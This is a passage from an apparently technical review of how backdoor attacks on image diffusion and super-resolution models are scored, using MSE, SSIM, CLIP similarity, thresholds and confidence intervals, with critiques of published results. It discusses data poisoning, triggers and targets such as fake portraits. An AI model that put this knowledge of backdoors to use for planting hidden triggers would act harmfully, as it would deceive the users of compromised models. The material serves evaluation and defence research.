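When an attack fails, the output is probably a blank picture. *DiffSafeMerge* reports 24 tests of its defence on CIFAR-10 with a hat as the target, all with an average MSE of 0.2406. Varied photographs would not give the same average to four decimal places, but black outputs would, because their MSE is always the average squared brightness of the target. A failed attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the trigger and returned an ordinary picture.

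Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, also found that failed backdoors returned black images, with some stray artefacts. Their black images had misleadingly low MSEs and high SSIMs, which can happen when much of the target is dark, so they printed an X in place of those scores. Their target was also a hat, so the two groups may have prepared the picture or scaled the pixels differently.

### Turning a distance into a success rate

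Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off for a success at an MSE of 0.05. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a PSNR of 13 decibels, or a typical error of about 57 of the 255 brightness steps. If pixels run from −1 to 1, every MSE is four times as large, so the same cut-off corresponds to 19 decibels, or about 29 steps.

A threshold of 13 decibels is lenient. In the earlier table, a plain grey patch scored 14 decibels against the striped patch, so it would count as a successful copy on the 0–1 scale even though it has no stripes.

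Suppose five outputs have MSEs of 0.01, 0.03, 0.045, 0.06 and 0.15 on the 0–1 scale. Their success rate depends on both the cut-off and the scale:

| MSE cut-off | Success rate, pixels from 0 to 1 | Success rate, pixels from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

The average MSE of these outputs is 0.059 on the 0–1 scale. That is above the 0.05 cut-off, although three of the five outputs pass. Zhang and colleagues' tests on merged face models show how little an average near the cut-off reveals:

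| Target | Average MSE | Average SSIM | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0.042 | 0.719 | 48% |
| Hat | 0.069 | 0.573 | 0% |
| Cat | 0.079 | 0.619 | 54% |

The model in the second row is still harmful. It combined two backdoored models, one with a hat as its target and one with a cat, and its outputs matched the cat in every test. Zhang and colleagues summarise each method by its highest success rate for any target, which is 100% here despite the 0% for the hat.

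Averages far below the cut-off are more informative, because the share of outputs at or above a cut-off can't exceed the average MSE divided by that cut-off. Chou and colleagues report no success rates, but at a poison rate of 10% their fine-tuned model had an average MSE of 0.0026 to the box. At most about 5% of its outputs (0.0026/0.05) could therefore fail the test that Zhang and colleagues use. At a poison rate of 5%, the fine-tuned model's average was 0.053, which is above the 0.05 cut-off, so this rule sets no limit.

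A looser cut-off can accept the wrong picture. On CIFAR-10, one pair of backdoored models was merged by three methods, and the merged models returned the hat in 99% to 100% of the tests for the hat. In the tests for the cat, the same merged models had average MSEs of 0.086 to 0.090 and no successes. They were probably returning the hat there too. If so, a cut-off of 0.10 would have accepted most of those hat images as matches for the cat.

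*BadRSSD* counts an attack as successful only if target MSE and clean FID, a measure of utility, both meet preset thresholds. Failure on such a test could mean a poor match or a poor image model, so readers need both scores as well as the pass-or-fail result.

### Seeds and repeated training

Zhang and colleagues tested their defence with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random noise. For each CIFAR-10 target, this gave three sets of 1,024 triggered outputs. None of the 3,072 matched the target, but zero matches in a sample doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The researchers therefore give a 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible true rates. With no successes in n outputs, its upper end is

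z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96. For 3,072 outputs this is 0.125%, and for the 768 outputs in each face test it is 0.498%. Papers that print only "0%" leave readers to work this out.

The interval helps show whether a small difference could be chance. In one case, the success rate with plain merging was 0.2% on a single seed, or two matches in 1,024 outputs. Its interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.7%, which overlaps with the defence's range of 0% to 0.125%, so the apparent improvement may be chance. In three other cases, the success rate with plain merging was 48% to 100%, and chance can't explain those differences.

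The three seeds vary only the sampling of outputs, not the training of the backdoored source models. Retraining may change the scores more. Chou and colleagues list the fine-tuned hat model at a 5% poison rate in two tables, apparently with the same settings. Its target SSIM is 0.312 in one and 0.675 in the other, a difference that its clean FIDs of 8.53 and 8.65 don't reflect.

The sampler, the procedure that removes the noise at each step, can also change the result. With the standard sampler, triggered outputs from one of Chou and colleagues' models, trained at a poison rate of 10%, had an MSE of 0.004 to the box. With DDIM, a faster sampler, the MSE was 0.114, slightly worse than the 0.106 of a model without a backdoor. A tester who used only DDIM could wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

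### Reading the scores together

Truong and Le compare their attack with two older ones on CIFAR-10. They report success rate, MSE and SSIM, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Poison rate | ASR | Target MSE | Target SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion | 5% | 16% | 0.187 | 0.172 |
| VillanDiffusion | 5% | 38% | 0.083 | 0.536 |
| TooBad | 5% | 98% | 0.004 | 0.953 |
| UIBDiffusion | 10% | 74% | 0.049 | 0.751 |
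| VillanDiffusion | 10% | 96% | 0.004 | 0.986 |
| TooBad | 10% | 99% | 0.002 | 0.961 |

In most rows, the average SSIM is close to the success rate, as expected if nearly every output is either a copy or a complete failure. The exception is VillanDiffusion at 5%, where the SSIM is well above the success rate, so many outputs probably resembled the hat without passing the test. A small change in the cut-off could change its success rate a lot.

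Truong and Le write that TooBad outperforms the other attacks on all metrics at a poison rate of 10%, but in their table VillanDiffusion has a higher SSIM than TooBad. Faint noise on a plain background could explain this, since such noise lowers SSIM much more than it raises MSE.

Comparing the scores can also expose mistakes. Truong and Le list a 70% success rate and an average MSE of 0.428 for VillanDiffusion on another kind of diffusion model. If the successes had MSEs near zero, the failures would have to average about 1.43, but the largest possible MSE on a 0–1 scale is 1. The pixels may have had a wider range, the success test may have been very loose, or someone may have misplaced a decimal point.

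Chou and colleagues have a similar entry in their tests of a defence that clips pixel values. At a poison rate of 10%, the MSE to the hat is 0.00108 and the SSIM is 0.283. At 5% and 20%, the MSEs are 0.124 and 0.109, with SSIMs of 0.208 and 0.282. The 0.00108 should almost certainly be 0.108. If it were correct, the backdoor would still have worked at least 98% of the time by the 0.05 cut-off.

### Denoising and super-resolution

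The table breaks down the summed SSIM scores that Jiang and colleagues report in *I2I Backdoor* for one network, an ESRGAN trained to remove noise from photographs. Each backdoored version responds to a different kind of trigger.

| Trigger | SSIM, clean output and ground truth | SSIM, triggered output and target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered network) | 0.911 | – | – |
| Patch | 0.499 | 0.973 | 1.472 |
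| Fixed noise | 0.591 | 0.997 | 1.588 |
| Colour shift | 0.789 | 0.999 | 1.788 |
| Computed pattern | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1.908 |

All four attacks reproduce the target image very well. The version with the computed pattern also kept almost all of its SSIM on clean photographs, but the version with the patch lost almost half, so anyone using it would notice something was wrong.

A low total can also have the opposite cause, a poor match between the triggered outputs and the target. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same network for super-resolution with a patch as the trigger, its total was only 1.123. It enlarged clean photographs nearly as well as the unaltered network (0.855 against 0.865), but its triggered outputs had an SSIM of 0.269 with the target.

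The total can be higher for a useless network than for a working one. Guo and colleagues measured an SSIM of about 0.10 between the attacker's picture in *I2I Backdoor* and ordinary photographs. A network that returned the attacker's picture for every input would therefore score 1 on triggered inputs and about 0.10 on clean ones, for a total of about 1.10. An unaltered super-resolution network that ignored the trigger would score about 0.865 on clean inputs and perhaps 0.10 on triggered ones, for a total of about 0.97.

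The same comparison gave a PSNR of 5.25 decibels, a useful baseline for failed attacks. In *BadRefSR*, Yang and colleagues found that one trigger, a colour shift, did not work on the MASA-SR network. Compared with the target, the triggered outputs had PSNRs of 6.2 to 9.4 decibels and SSIMs of 0.057 to 0.064 across three test sets. Two unrelated pictures would get about the same scores.

Their results for a second network, TTSR, are harder to classify. With two of the triggers, the outputs averaged a PSNR of 13.35 decibels and an SSIM of 0.104. That PSNR corresponds to an MSE of 0.046 on the 0–1 scale, which would pass the 0.05 cut-off. But an SSIM so close to zero suggests that the network did not reproduce the target's structure. A flat or very blurred picture with roughly the right brightness could get both scores. Adding a minimum SSIM to the success test would exclude such a picture.

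Average PSNR can also hide occasional failures. Yang and colleagues show examples of triggered inputs that fail to produce the target at low poison rates. If nine outputs in ten score 30 decibels and the tenth scores 8, the average is 27.8 decibels, which looks like consistent success, whereas a 90% success rate makes it clear that one output in ten failed.

### A classifier in place of a pixel test

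Triggered outputs in *BadSR* carry only some features of the target image, so an attack can work as intended and still get a poor pixel score. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 classifier to decide whether an output shows the target. It was right on 92.42% of its own test images. By this measure, *BadSR* succeeded on 81% to 90% of triggered inputs, depending on the network and the photographs.

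The classifier's mistakes affect these rates. If it misses a share m of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, then

measured rate = true rate · (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) · f

For the LIIF network on DIV2K photographs, the measured success rate was 85.7%. If the classifier missed 7.6% of real successes and never accepted a failure, the true rate would be 92.8%. If it accepted 7.6% of failures (f = 7.6%), though, unaltered networks should also show a success rate of about 7.6%. Guo and colleagues list 0.00% for them in every test, which suggests that the classifier rarely accepted failures.

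Guo and colleagues also tested a practical effect by giving triggered outputs to ordinary image classifiers and counting each wrong answer as a success. For LIIF and an ordinary ResNet-50, the success rate was 74.9%. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, because the same classifier was wrong on 12.75% of the backdoored network's clean outputs. A high success rate doesn't show that a viewer would recognise the target, because a classifier can respond to texture that people would not notice.

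### Targets that pixel scores can't test

Even with one fixed target, a pixel test can reject a shifted copy that a viewer would accept. For example, the target might be a white 14×14-pixel box on a black 32×32-pixel background. If the model returns the box two pixels to the side, 56 of the 1,024 pixels are wrong and the MSE is 0.055, so the copy fails. If it returns the box in the right place at half its brightness, the MSE is 0.048 and the copy passes. Researchers can allow for shifts by moving each output a few pixels in every direction and keeping the lowest MSE. They should apply the same search to a clean model, because the search also makes accidental matches more likely.

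**A patch in a normal picture.** A small patch hardly changes whole-image scores, but researchers can measure MSE and SSIM inside the patch if its position is fixed.

If the attacker would accept any picture from a short list, researchers can compare each output with all of them and use the closest. A longer list makes accidental matches more likely, so researchers also need to report how often a clean model's outputs pass the same test.

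If the attacker's target is a style, such as black and white, there is no fixed image to compare the output with. A program can still test for black and white by measuring how far each pixel's red, green and blue values differ, because they are equal in a grey pixel. Other styles, such as watercolour, have no such simple rule.

If the attacker's target is a kind of object, such as any cat, the test has to recognise what the picture shows, which requires a classifier, a person or a score such as CLIP similarity. An average of many cat pictures can't serve as the target, because it would be a blur, and blurry outputs would match it better than clear pictures of cats.

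## What does a CLIP score measure?

Unlike pixel scores, CLIP similarity can test for a target defined by content, such as any picture of a cat. How much we can learn about two pictures from the cosine between their embeddings depends on how CLIP was trained to embed them.

### Two encoders and a matching task

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a text. Radford and colleagues trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet.

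Each training step used 32,768 of these pairs. For every image, the program computed the cosine similarity with all 32,768 texts and turned the results into probabilities:

p(text j | image) = exp(s · cos_j) / Σ_k exp(s · cos_k)

Here cos_j is the cosine between the image and text j, and s is a learned multiplier capped at 100. Training raised the probability of the text that belonged to the image and, when each text was compared with all the images, the probability of the image that belonged to it. Researchers call this contrastive training because the model learns by contrasting right pairs with wrong ones.

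Suppose s is 100, the right text has a cosine of 0.30 and all the others have 0.20. The right text gets a probability of about 40%. If the others drop to 0.15, the right text's probability rises to 99%. Adding the same amount to every cosine changes nothing, so 0.80 against 0.65 would also give 99%. Training therefore depends on the gap between the cosines of the right and wrong texts, and the right text can have a low cosine.

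The encoders also limit what can affect the score. The widely used version ViT-B/32 takes 224×224-pixel images as input, so larger images lose fine detail before they reach the network. Radford and colleagues capped texts at 76 tokens (words or parts of words), so the end of a long prompt may not affect the score.

### From cosine to CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to grade captions without comparing them with captions written by people. They put "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, compute its cosine with the image, and rescale the result:

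CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(image, caption), 0)

The maximum replaces negative cosines with zero, although Hessel and colleagues never observed any. Their cosines ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 gives scores from roughly 0 to 1. Scores can exceed 1, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formal upper limit as 2.5.

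CLIPScore multiplies a positive cosine by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.75. Some papers report the cosine itself as the "CLIP score", and others multiply either value by 100, so the same picture and text may score 0.30, 0.75, 30 or 75. Rescaling does not change any ranking, but it changes the size of differences, so a drop of 0.02 in the cosine is a drop of 0.05 in CLIPScore.

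Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore works well for literal descriptions. They took 250 personal photographs that had never been online, so CLIP could not have memorized them, and captioned each one with two programs. In 86% of cases, CLIPScore was higher for the caption that at least two of three judges preferred. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched the judges' preference in 72% of cases. In another test, CLIPScore was higher 87% of the time for a correct caption than for a copy with one noun replaced by a similar but wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle".

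The CLIP score did much worse on news photographs, where it matched people's choice between two captions only 65% of the time. METEOR, an older measure that compares a caption's words with those of a reference caption, matched it 93% of the time. News captions often contain names and events that nobody could check from the picture alone.

A CLIP score also doesn't show which part of a text is wrong. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph whose caption wrongly mentions a snowboard. The CLIPScore is still 61.3, probably on a scale multiplied by 100, which would make the cosine about 0.25. The caption correctly mentions the man and the snowy slope, which may raise the score.

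### Why 0.3 can be high and 0.6 can be low

Image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of CLIP's shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) examined it. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) cites later work that traces the gap to an imbalance of information, since a photograph contains much more than its caption mentions.

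Three invented embeddings with two numbers each show the effect:

- the text "a photo of a cat" is (1, 0)
- a photograph of a cat is (0.3, 0.95)
- a photograph of a bridge is (0.1, 0.995)

The text has a cosine of 0.30 with the cat photograph and 0.10 with the bridge photograph, so it matches the right one. The two photographs show quite different things, but they have a cosine of 0.98 with each other because both are images.

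Two dimensions leave little room, so the example exaggerates the similarity between the photographs. A slightly richer model gives more realistic numbers. Let every image embedding have a part that all images share, which supplies 0.6 of its squared length, and a part that reflects its own content, which supplies the other 0.4. Texts work the same way, but their shared part is at right angles to the images' shared part. If c is the cosine between two content parts, then

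image–text cosine = 0.4 · c

image–image cosine = 0.6 + 0.4 · c

| Match in content (c) | Image and text | Two images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

In this invented model, a score of 0.3 between an image and a text is good, while 0.6 between two images means they have nothing in common except being images. Real scores depend on the CLIP version and the images, so researchers need to measure the scores of unrelated pairs before interpreting a value.

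CLIPScore multiplies the image–caption cosine by 2.5, partly because these cosines were generally lower than cosines between two texts. Hessel and colleagues also offer a version that combines the image–caption score with the cosine between the caption and a human-written one, and the factor gives the two parts roughly equal weight.

A paper that reports a "CLIP score" of 0.8 needs to specify which measure it used. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between an image and a text would be far above the usual range. A CLIPScore of 0.8 indicates a good match, while a CLIP image similarity of 0.8 may be unremarkable.

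### The right words on the wrong objects

CLIP is good at detecting a wrong noun but poor at detecting when a caption's words are correct but misplaced. Koishigarina and colleagues tested it on pictures of two objects, each paired with a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and the same caption with the colours swapped. CLIP gave the correct caption the higher cosine similarity 58% of the time on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn shapes, and 53% and 50% of the time on two sets of computer-drawn animals, where guessing would give 50% on all three. Researchers compare this behaviour to a bag of words, a list that records which words occur but not how they fit together.

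The embeddings do contain the information, however. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read an object's colour from a single embedding. On CLEVR, with eight possible colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts. The fault therefore lies in the comparison between image and text embeddings.

An invented example shows how a cosine can miss information that both embeddings contain. Let the first number record the objects and colours present. Texts use the second number to record which colour belongs to which object, and images use the third:

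- the correct caption is (1, 0.5, 0)
- the swapped caption is (1, −0.5, 0)
- the image is (1, 0, 0.5)

Both captions have a cosine of 0.8 with the image, because the cosine doesn't multiply a caption's second number by the image's third. If a program first moves each caption's second number to the third position, the correct caption scores 1 and the swapped one scores 0.6.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a correction of this kind, which multiplies every text embedding by one matrix and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. They trained the matrix on correct captions and versions with the attributes swapped. Accuracy rose to 95% on CLEVR and to 97% and 94% on the animals.

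The gains were smaller on real photographs. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% in a test of attributes and from 63% to 82% in a test of relations between objects. The corrected version was slightly worse at recognizing single objects. The map largely repairs the fault in simple scenes, but ordinary CLIP scores don't use it. If an attacker's target were a red car beside a blue house, an image of a blue car beside a red house might get almost the same CLIP text score.

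### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

Comparing two images avoids the mismatch between image and text, but CLIP can give similar embeddings to images that look different. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched two large photograph collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

The two cut-offs are on different scales, so on their own they don't prove that the pictures differ in any way that matters. Tong and colleagues inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences in 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly, so the differences were easy to see.

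The questions fell into nine groups, including direction, number, position, viewpoint and lettering. For a second test, Tong and colleagues collected 15 image pairs per group and wrote a short description of each image. A model passed a pair only if it matched both images to the right descriptions. Guessing would pass about a quarter of the pairs. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 passed 19.3% overall, including 53.3% of the pairs that differed in colour and appearance but only 6.7% of those that differed in lettering.

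Tong and colleagues had used ViT-L-14 to find the difficult pairs, which helps explain the below-chance result. Newer and larger CLIP-type models did better, but the best one tested still passed only 39.3% of the pairs.

*un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained the image encoder further by connecting it to a generator that draws a picture from a CLIP embedding. The training kept the generator fixed and adjusted the encoder so that its embeddings gave the generator more of the detail it needed to reconstruct the original image. ViT-L-14's result rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, or from 26 to 44 of the 135 pairs. However, the retrained model passed none of the 15 pairs on direction, down from two before the retraining.

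CLIP image similarity and CMMD can therefore both miss a difference in the detail that a tester cares about. For example, a mirrored copy of the target, or one with different lettering, might have a CLIP similarity nearly as high as that of an exact copy.

### Does extra detail lower the score?

A prompt usually mentions only part of what a good picture contains. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP penalizes the rest. They show examples in which a plain picture scores higher than a more detailed one for the same prompt, and explain them with an approximate formula:

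CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in text · information in image)

In an invented example, a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture contains 4 units and shares 3 of them with the prompt, so it scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A detailed picture contains 9 units, including all 4 from the prompt, and scores 4/√(4 × 9) ≈ 0.67, which is lower even though it follows the prompt better.

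Under the formula, extra detail can lower a CLIP score, but the larger test by Ba and colleagues does not show that it usually does. They had a language model expand simple prompts, then generated detailed pictures from the expanded versions. These scored higher than ordinary pictures 52.8% of the time. If extra detail normally lowered the score, the share would be well below 50%. Neither kind of picture seems to have much of an advantage, which makes the CLIP score a poor measure of image quality but not a consistently biased one.

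Training a model to raise its CLIP score can still make its images worse by another measure. When Ba and colleagues did this with a recent version of Stable Diffusion, an automatic rating of the images' attractiveness fell from 6.29 to 5.18.

In tests of utility, a backdoored model that generates plainer pictures than the clean model may get the same CLIP text score or even a higher one.

### Which CLIP, and how much a cosine means

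"CLIP" now refers to a family of models. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), researchers have trained versions on several datasets, including LAION-2B, whose creators used OpenAI's CLIP to choose the image–text pairs. A model trained on LAION-2B may share some of the original's biases, so agreement between their scores is weaker evidence than it seems.

The CLIP version is often a software setting. The documentation of IQA-PyTorch, a library of image quality scores, lists ViT-B/32 as the default for CLIPScore, but users can choose another version. Hessel and colleagues warn that their factor of 2.5 suits only ViT-B/32, because other versions may produce a different range of cosines. The choice also affects how well the score detects errors. Nam and colleagues tested how well CLIPScore separates correct captions from captions with one wrong noun. Average precision,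 which is 1 for a perfect separation, was 0.707 with ViT-B/32 and 0.763 with the larger ViT-H/14.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection, arguing that cosines can be arbitrary. It studies simple linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model predicts a person's interest in a film by multiplying matching entries of their two embeddings and adding the products. Tripling the first entry for every film and dividing the first entry for every person by three leaves all the predictions the same but changes the cosines between films. For example, films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but after the change they are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Because the predictions are the same in both cases, they can't be used to decide which cosine is right.

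This exact argument does not apply to CLIP's image–text cosines, because CLIP trains on the cosines themselves and such stretching would change them. But training never compares two images. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the cat photograph at (0.3, 0.95) has a cosine of 0.30 with the text. A second photograph at (0.3, −0.95) has the same cosine with it, but the cosine between the two photographs is −0.82. Real training uses millions of texts, which restrict the positions of images far more than a single text does. Still, CLIP image similarity is a by-product of training, so experiments are needed to check whether it matches what people mean by similar pictures.

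### Two text scores for one triggered picture

In tests of text-to-image models, the input is a prompt and the output a picture. Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, tested backdoors in Stable Diffusion that replaced one object with another or changed the style. They computed two cosines for each picture from a triggered prompt:

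target score = cos(triggered picture, target text)

benign score = cos(triggered picture, benign text)

If the user asks for a dog in an umbrella and the attacker wants a cat, the benign text is the user's request and the target text is the same sentence with "cat" in place of "dog". A successful backdoor should have a high target score and a low benign score. To show how high the target score could reasonably go, Zhai and colleagues gave the target text to a clean model and scored its pictures. The clean model's score is a better reference point than 1, which no real picture and text would reach.

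The two scores are more useful together. An image of a cat in an umbrella still matches much of the sentence about the dog, so the benign score won't fall to zero. If the target is a watercolour style, the benign score may barely fall, because a watercolour of a dog is still a picture of a dog. If the model returns a meaningless blur, the benign score falls even though the attack has failed, but the target score falls too.

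As with SSIM, average CLIP scores can hide a mixture of successes and failures. Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize altered pictures and measured an ASR of 65.8% for the change from dog to cat. Suppose, hypothetically, that a picture of a cat scores 0.29 for the target text and 0.22 for the benign text, and a picture of a dog scores the reverse. If 66% of the pictures show cats, the averages are about 0.27 and 0.24. A model that always drew something between a cat and a dog could have the same averages. The individual scores would form two separate groups in the first case and one in the second.

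### Damage near the target concept

CLIP text scores can also measure how well a backdoored model follows clean prompts. Earlier work on Rickrolling, an attack that alters Stable Diffusion's text encoder, reported that the average score fell only slightly, from about 0.30 for the clean model to 0.28. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) suspected that the average hid greater damage on prompts related to the backdoor target. If the scores for 1% of a test set's prompts each fell by 0.10, the average would fall by only 0.001.

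They tested a backdoor whose target was a black-and-white style. They wrote 120 clean prompts that asked for such a style in various words, such as "a grayscale photo of a cat", and 120 control prompts with neutral words such as "photo". For each prompt x, the clean and backdoored models generated a picture from the same random seed, and Chen and Zhu computed the difference:

Δs(x) = s(x, backdoored picture) − s(x, clean picture)

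Here s is the CLIP text score. Some prompts score higher than others even when the pictures fit equally well, and comparing two pictures for the same prompt removes much of that variation. Chen and Zhu also computed all scores with a separate, unaltered CLIP. This was essential because the attack had changed Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP. If they had scored with the altered encoder, they could not have separated damage to the pictures from errors in the scoring.

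CLIP scores for the black-and-white prompts fell by up to 0.10, about a third of the usual value, while the changes for the control prompts stayed near zero. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). In the examples, the backdoored model produced colour or cartoon-like pictures when asked for black-and-white ones, although the prompts contained no trigger.

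The test treats the 120 prompts as independent, but they combine only 20 subjects with six descriptions of the style, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions and found little change, but they scored that encoder only on general prompts. Scoring it on the black-and-white prompts would show more directly whether the damage comes from the backdoor or from any fine-tuning.

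When the backdoor's target was a dog, by contrast, prompts about dogs did not differ significantly from the controls (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu point to the worst-affected prompts, where the drop at the 5% mark was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls. That gap is tiny, and at the 1% mark the controls did slightly worse, so this is little evidence of damage. The dog pictures may still have changed in ways that CLIP doesn't detect.

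## Can CLIP similarity tell whether an image is malicious?

CLIP similarity can show that an output resembles a picture the attacker chose, but not whether that picture is malicious. One of the three backdoor targets in *MixBridge*, called Fake Face, consists of ordinary portraits of one person. If the model returns such a portrait instead of enlarging the user's photograph, the attack has succeeded, but a filter for pornography or violence would not flag the output. The portrait does harm only if someone mistakes it for a picture of the person in the user's photograph, for example in an identity check.

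A tester therefore has to decide which of these questions to answer:

- Does the output resemble the attacker's picture?
- Does it show a prohibited kind of content, such as nudity?
- Is it harmful where it appears?

CLIP image similarity measures only how much two images resemble each other, and a content classifier detects only prohibited content. Neither measures harm in context, which depends on who sees the image and what they believe about it, and the pixels don't contain that information. The same photograph of a gun could be court evidence, an advertisement or a threat.

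### Where the scale starts

Each backdoor has ten target pictures, and Qin and colleagues assign one of them to each triggered input. They count an output as a success if the cosine similarity between its CLIP embedding and its target's exceeds 0.7. The table averages the results over all three backdoors, both for models that had learned all three and for clean models that had learned none.

| Task | Model | Target MSE | CLIP image similarity | ASR |
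|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging faces | Clean network | 0.367 | 0.584 | 0% |
| Enlarging faces | Single network | 0.031 | 0.716 | 60.9% |
| Enlarging faces | Combination, uneven weights | 0.012 | 0.889 | 96.5% |
| Enlarging faces | Combination, equal weights | 0.011 | 0.889 | 97.0% |
| Inpainting | Clean network | 0.420 | 0.445 | 0% |
| Inpainting | Single network | 0.012 | 0.936 | 89.9% |
| Inpainting | Combination, uneven weights | 0.006 | 0.959 | 99.0% |
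| Inpainting | Combination, equal weights | 0.006 | 0.955 | 99.3% |

The clean networks' outputs have nothing to do with the targets, so their similarities of 0.584 and 0.445 are the real starting points of the scale. A simple conversion takes this into account:

adjusted similarity = (similarity − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The rescaled score is 0 for a clean model's average output and 1 for an exact copy. On this scale, the cut-off of 0.7 becomes 0.28 for faces and 0.46 for inpainting, so it is considerably stricter for inpainting.

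Without the baseline, a failure can look like a partial success. Qin and colleagues tested whether a defence could reconstruct the trigger of a backdoored face model. With the reconstructed trigger, the model's outputs had a similarity of 0.60 to the target, compared with 0.94 with the real trigger. The clean network also scores about 0.60, so the reconstruction had failed.

Near the baseline, the score is also a poor indicator of content. The clean face network's outputs had an average similarity of 0.598 to the Fake Face portraits and 0.590 to the pornographic photographs. These averages are almost the same, even though two portraits of different people have much more in common than a portrait and a pornographic photograph.

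### Near-copies that fail the test

A CLIP test can be stricter than a pixel test, even though CLIP tolerates small shifts. For the Fake Face target, the outputs of the single face network with three backdoors had an average CLIP similarity of 0.731 and a success rate of 68.7%, so almost a third failed the CLIP test. But their average MSE was only 0.016, compared with 0.307 for the clean network.

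If the failed outputs had been ordinary enlarged faces, they alone would have raised the average MSE to about 0.096 (0.313 × 0.307). At most about 5% of all outputs can have been that far from the attacker's portrait. Most of the failures must therefore have been much closer to it than an ordinary face, yet they still scored 0.7 or less.

These MSEs almost certainly use pixels from −1 to 1. On a 0–1 scale, an MSE of 0.307 would mean a typical error of more than half the range from black to white, which is implausible for two ordinary portraits. The average of 0.016 becomes 0.004 on the 0–1 scale, or a PSNR of about 24 decibels. At least 92% of the outputs would then pass the MSE cut-off of 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues use, while 68.7% pass the CLIP test.

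Blur could explain the disagreement, because a blurry copy can have a low MSE but lack the details that CLIP responds to. Qin and colleagues note that the single network's triggered outputs had "vague details" in the inpainting tests. We can't tell from the scores which test is right for the faces. If viewers would still recognise the attacker's chosen person in a blurry portrait, the CLIP test understates the success rate.

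### What the cut-off hides

When Qin and colleagues varied the poison rate, they used a combination with only the Fake Face backdoor. Its success rate hardly changed, but the quality of the copies did.

| Poison rate | Target MSE | CLIP image similarity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0110 | 0.862 | 98.3% |
| 30% | 0.0071 | 0.919 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.0048 | 0.949 | 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.0013 | 0.951 | 100% |
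| 90% | 0.0008 | 0.952 | 100% |

When the poison rate drops from 90% to 10%, the MSE becomes about 14 times as high and the similarity falls by 0.09, but the success rate falls by only 1.7 percentage points. Nearly all the outputs were so far above the 0.7 threshold that they could get noticeably worse and still pass.

A higher cut-off would have shown the decline. If the similarities at the 10% poison rate roughly follow a bell curve, a mean of 0.862 with 1.7% of outputs at or below 0.7 implies a standard deviation of about 0.076. About 79% of the outputs would exceed 0.8, and about 31% would exceed 0.9. The real distribution may have a different shape, so a plot of the individual similarities would be more useful than this estimate.

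Average similarity and success rate can rank two models in opposite orders. Qin and colleagues trained several face models on two backdoors, Fake Face and the pornographic photographs. On Fake Face, the combination with uneven weights made better copies on average than the single network, with a higher similarity (0.856 against 0.800) and a lower MSE, but its success rate was lower (92.3% against 95.4%).

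Small gaps between models may also be due to chance. In the paper's two sets of results for three backdoors, the single face network succeeded 60.9% and 64.8% of the time. The combination with uneven weights succeeded 96.5% and 98.5% of the time, with similarities of 0.889 and 0.937.

### When 33% means that a backdoor works

The paper's main tables average over all three backdoors even when a model learned only one. The combination with uneven weights that learned only Fake Face is listed with a success rate of 33.2%, although its rate was 99.5% for Fake Face and 0% for each of the other two. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the Fake Face backdoor usually fails.

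The average similarity has the same problem. The three values, 0.928, 0.578 and 0.587, average 0.698, which is just under the cut-off, but no typical output had a similarity near that.

One of the separate results contradicts the paper's own success rule. A face model that had learned Fake Face and the pornographic photographs was tested on the third target, pornographic anime pictures, which it had not learned. <br>The paper lists an average similarity of 0.7008 and a success rate of 0%. If no output exceeded 0.7, the average couldn't exceed it either. More generally, with a cut-off of c,

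success rate ≥ (average similarity − c) / (1 − c)

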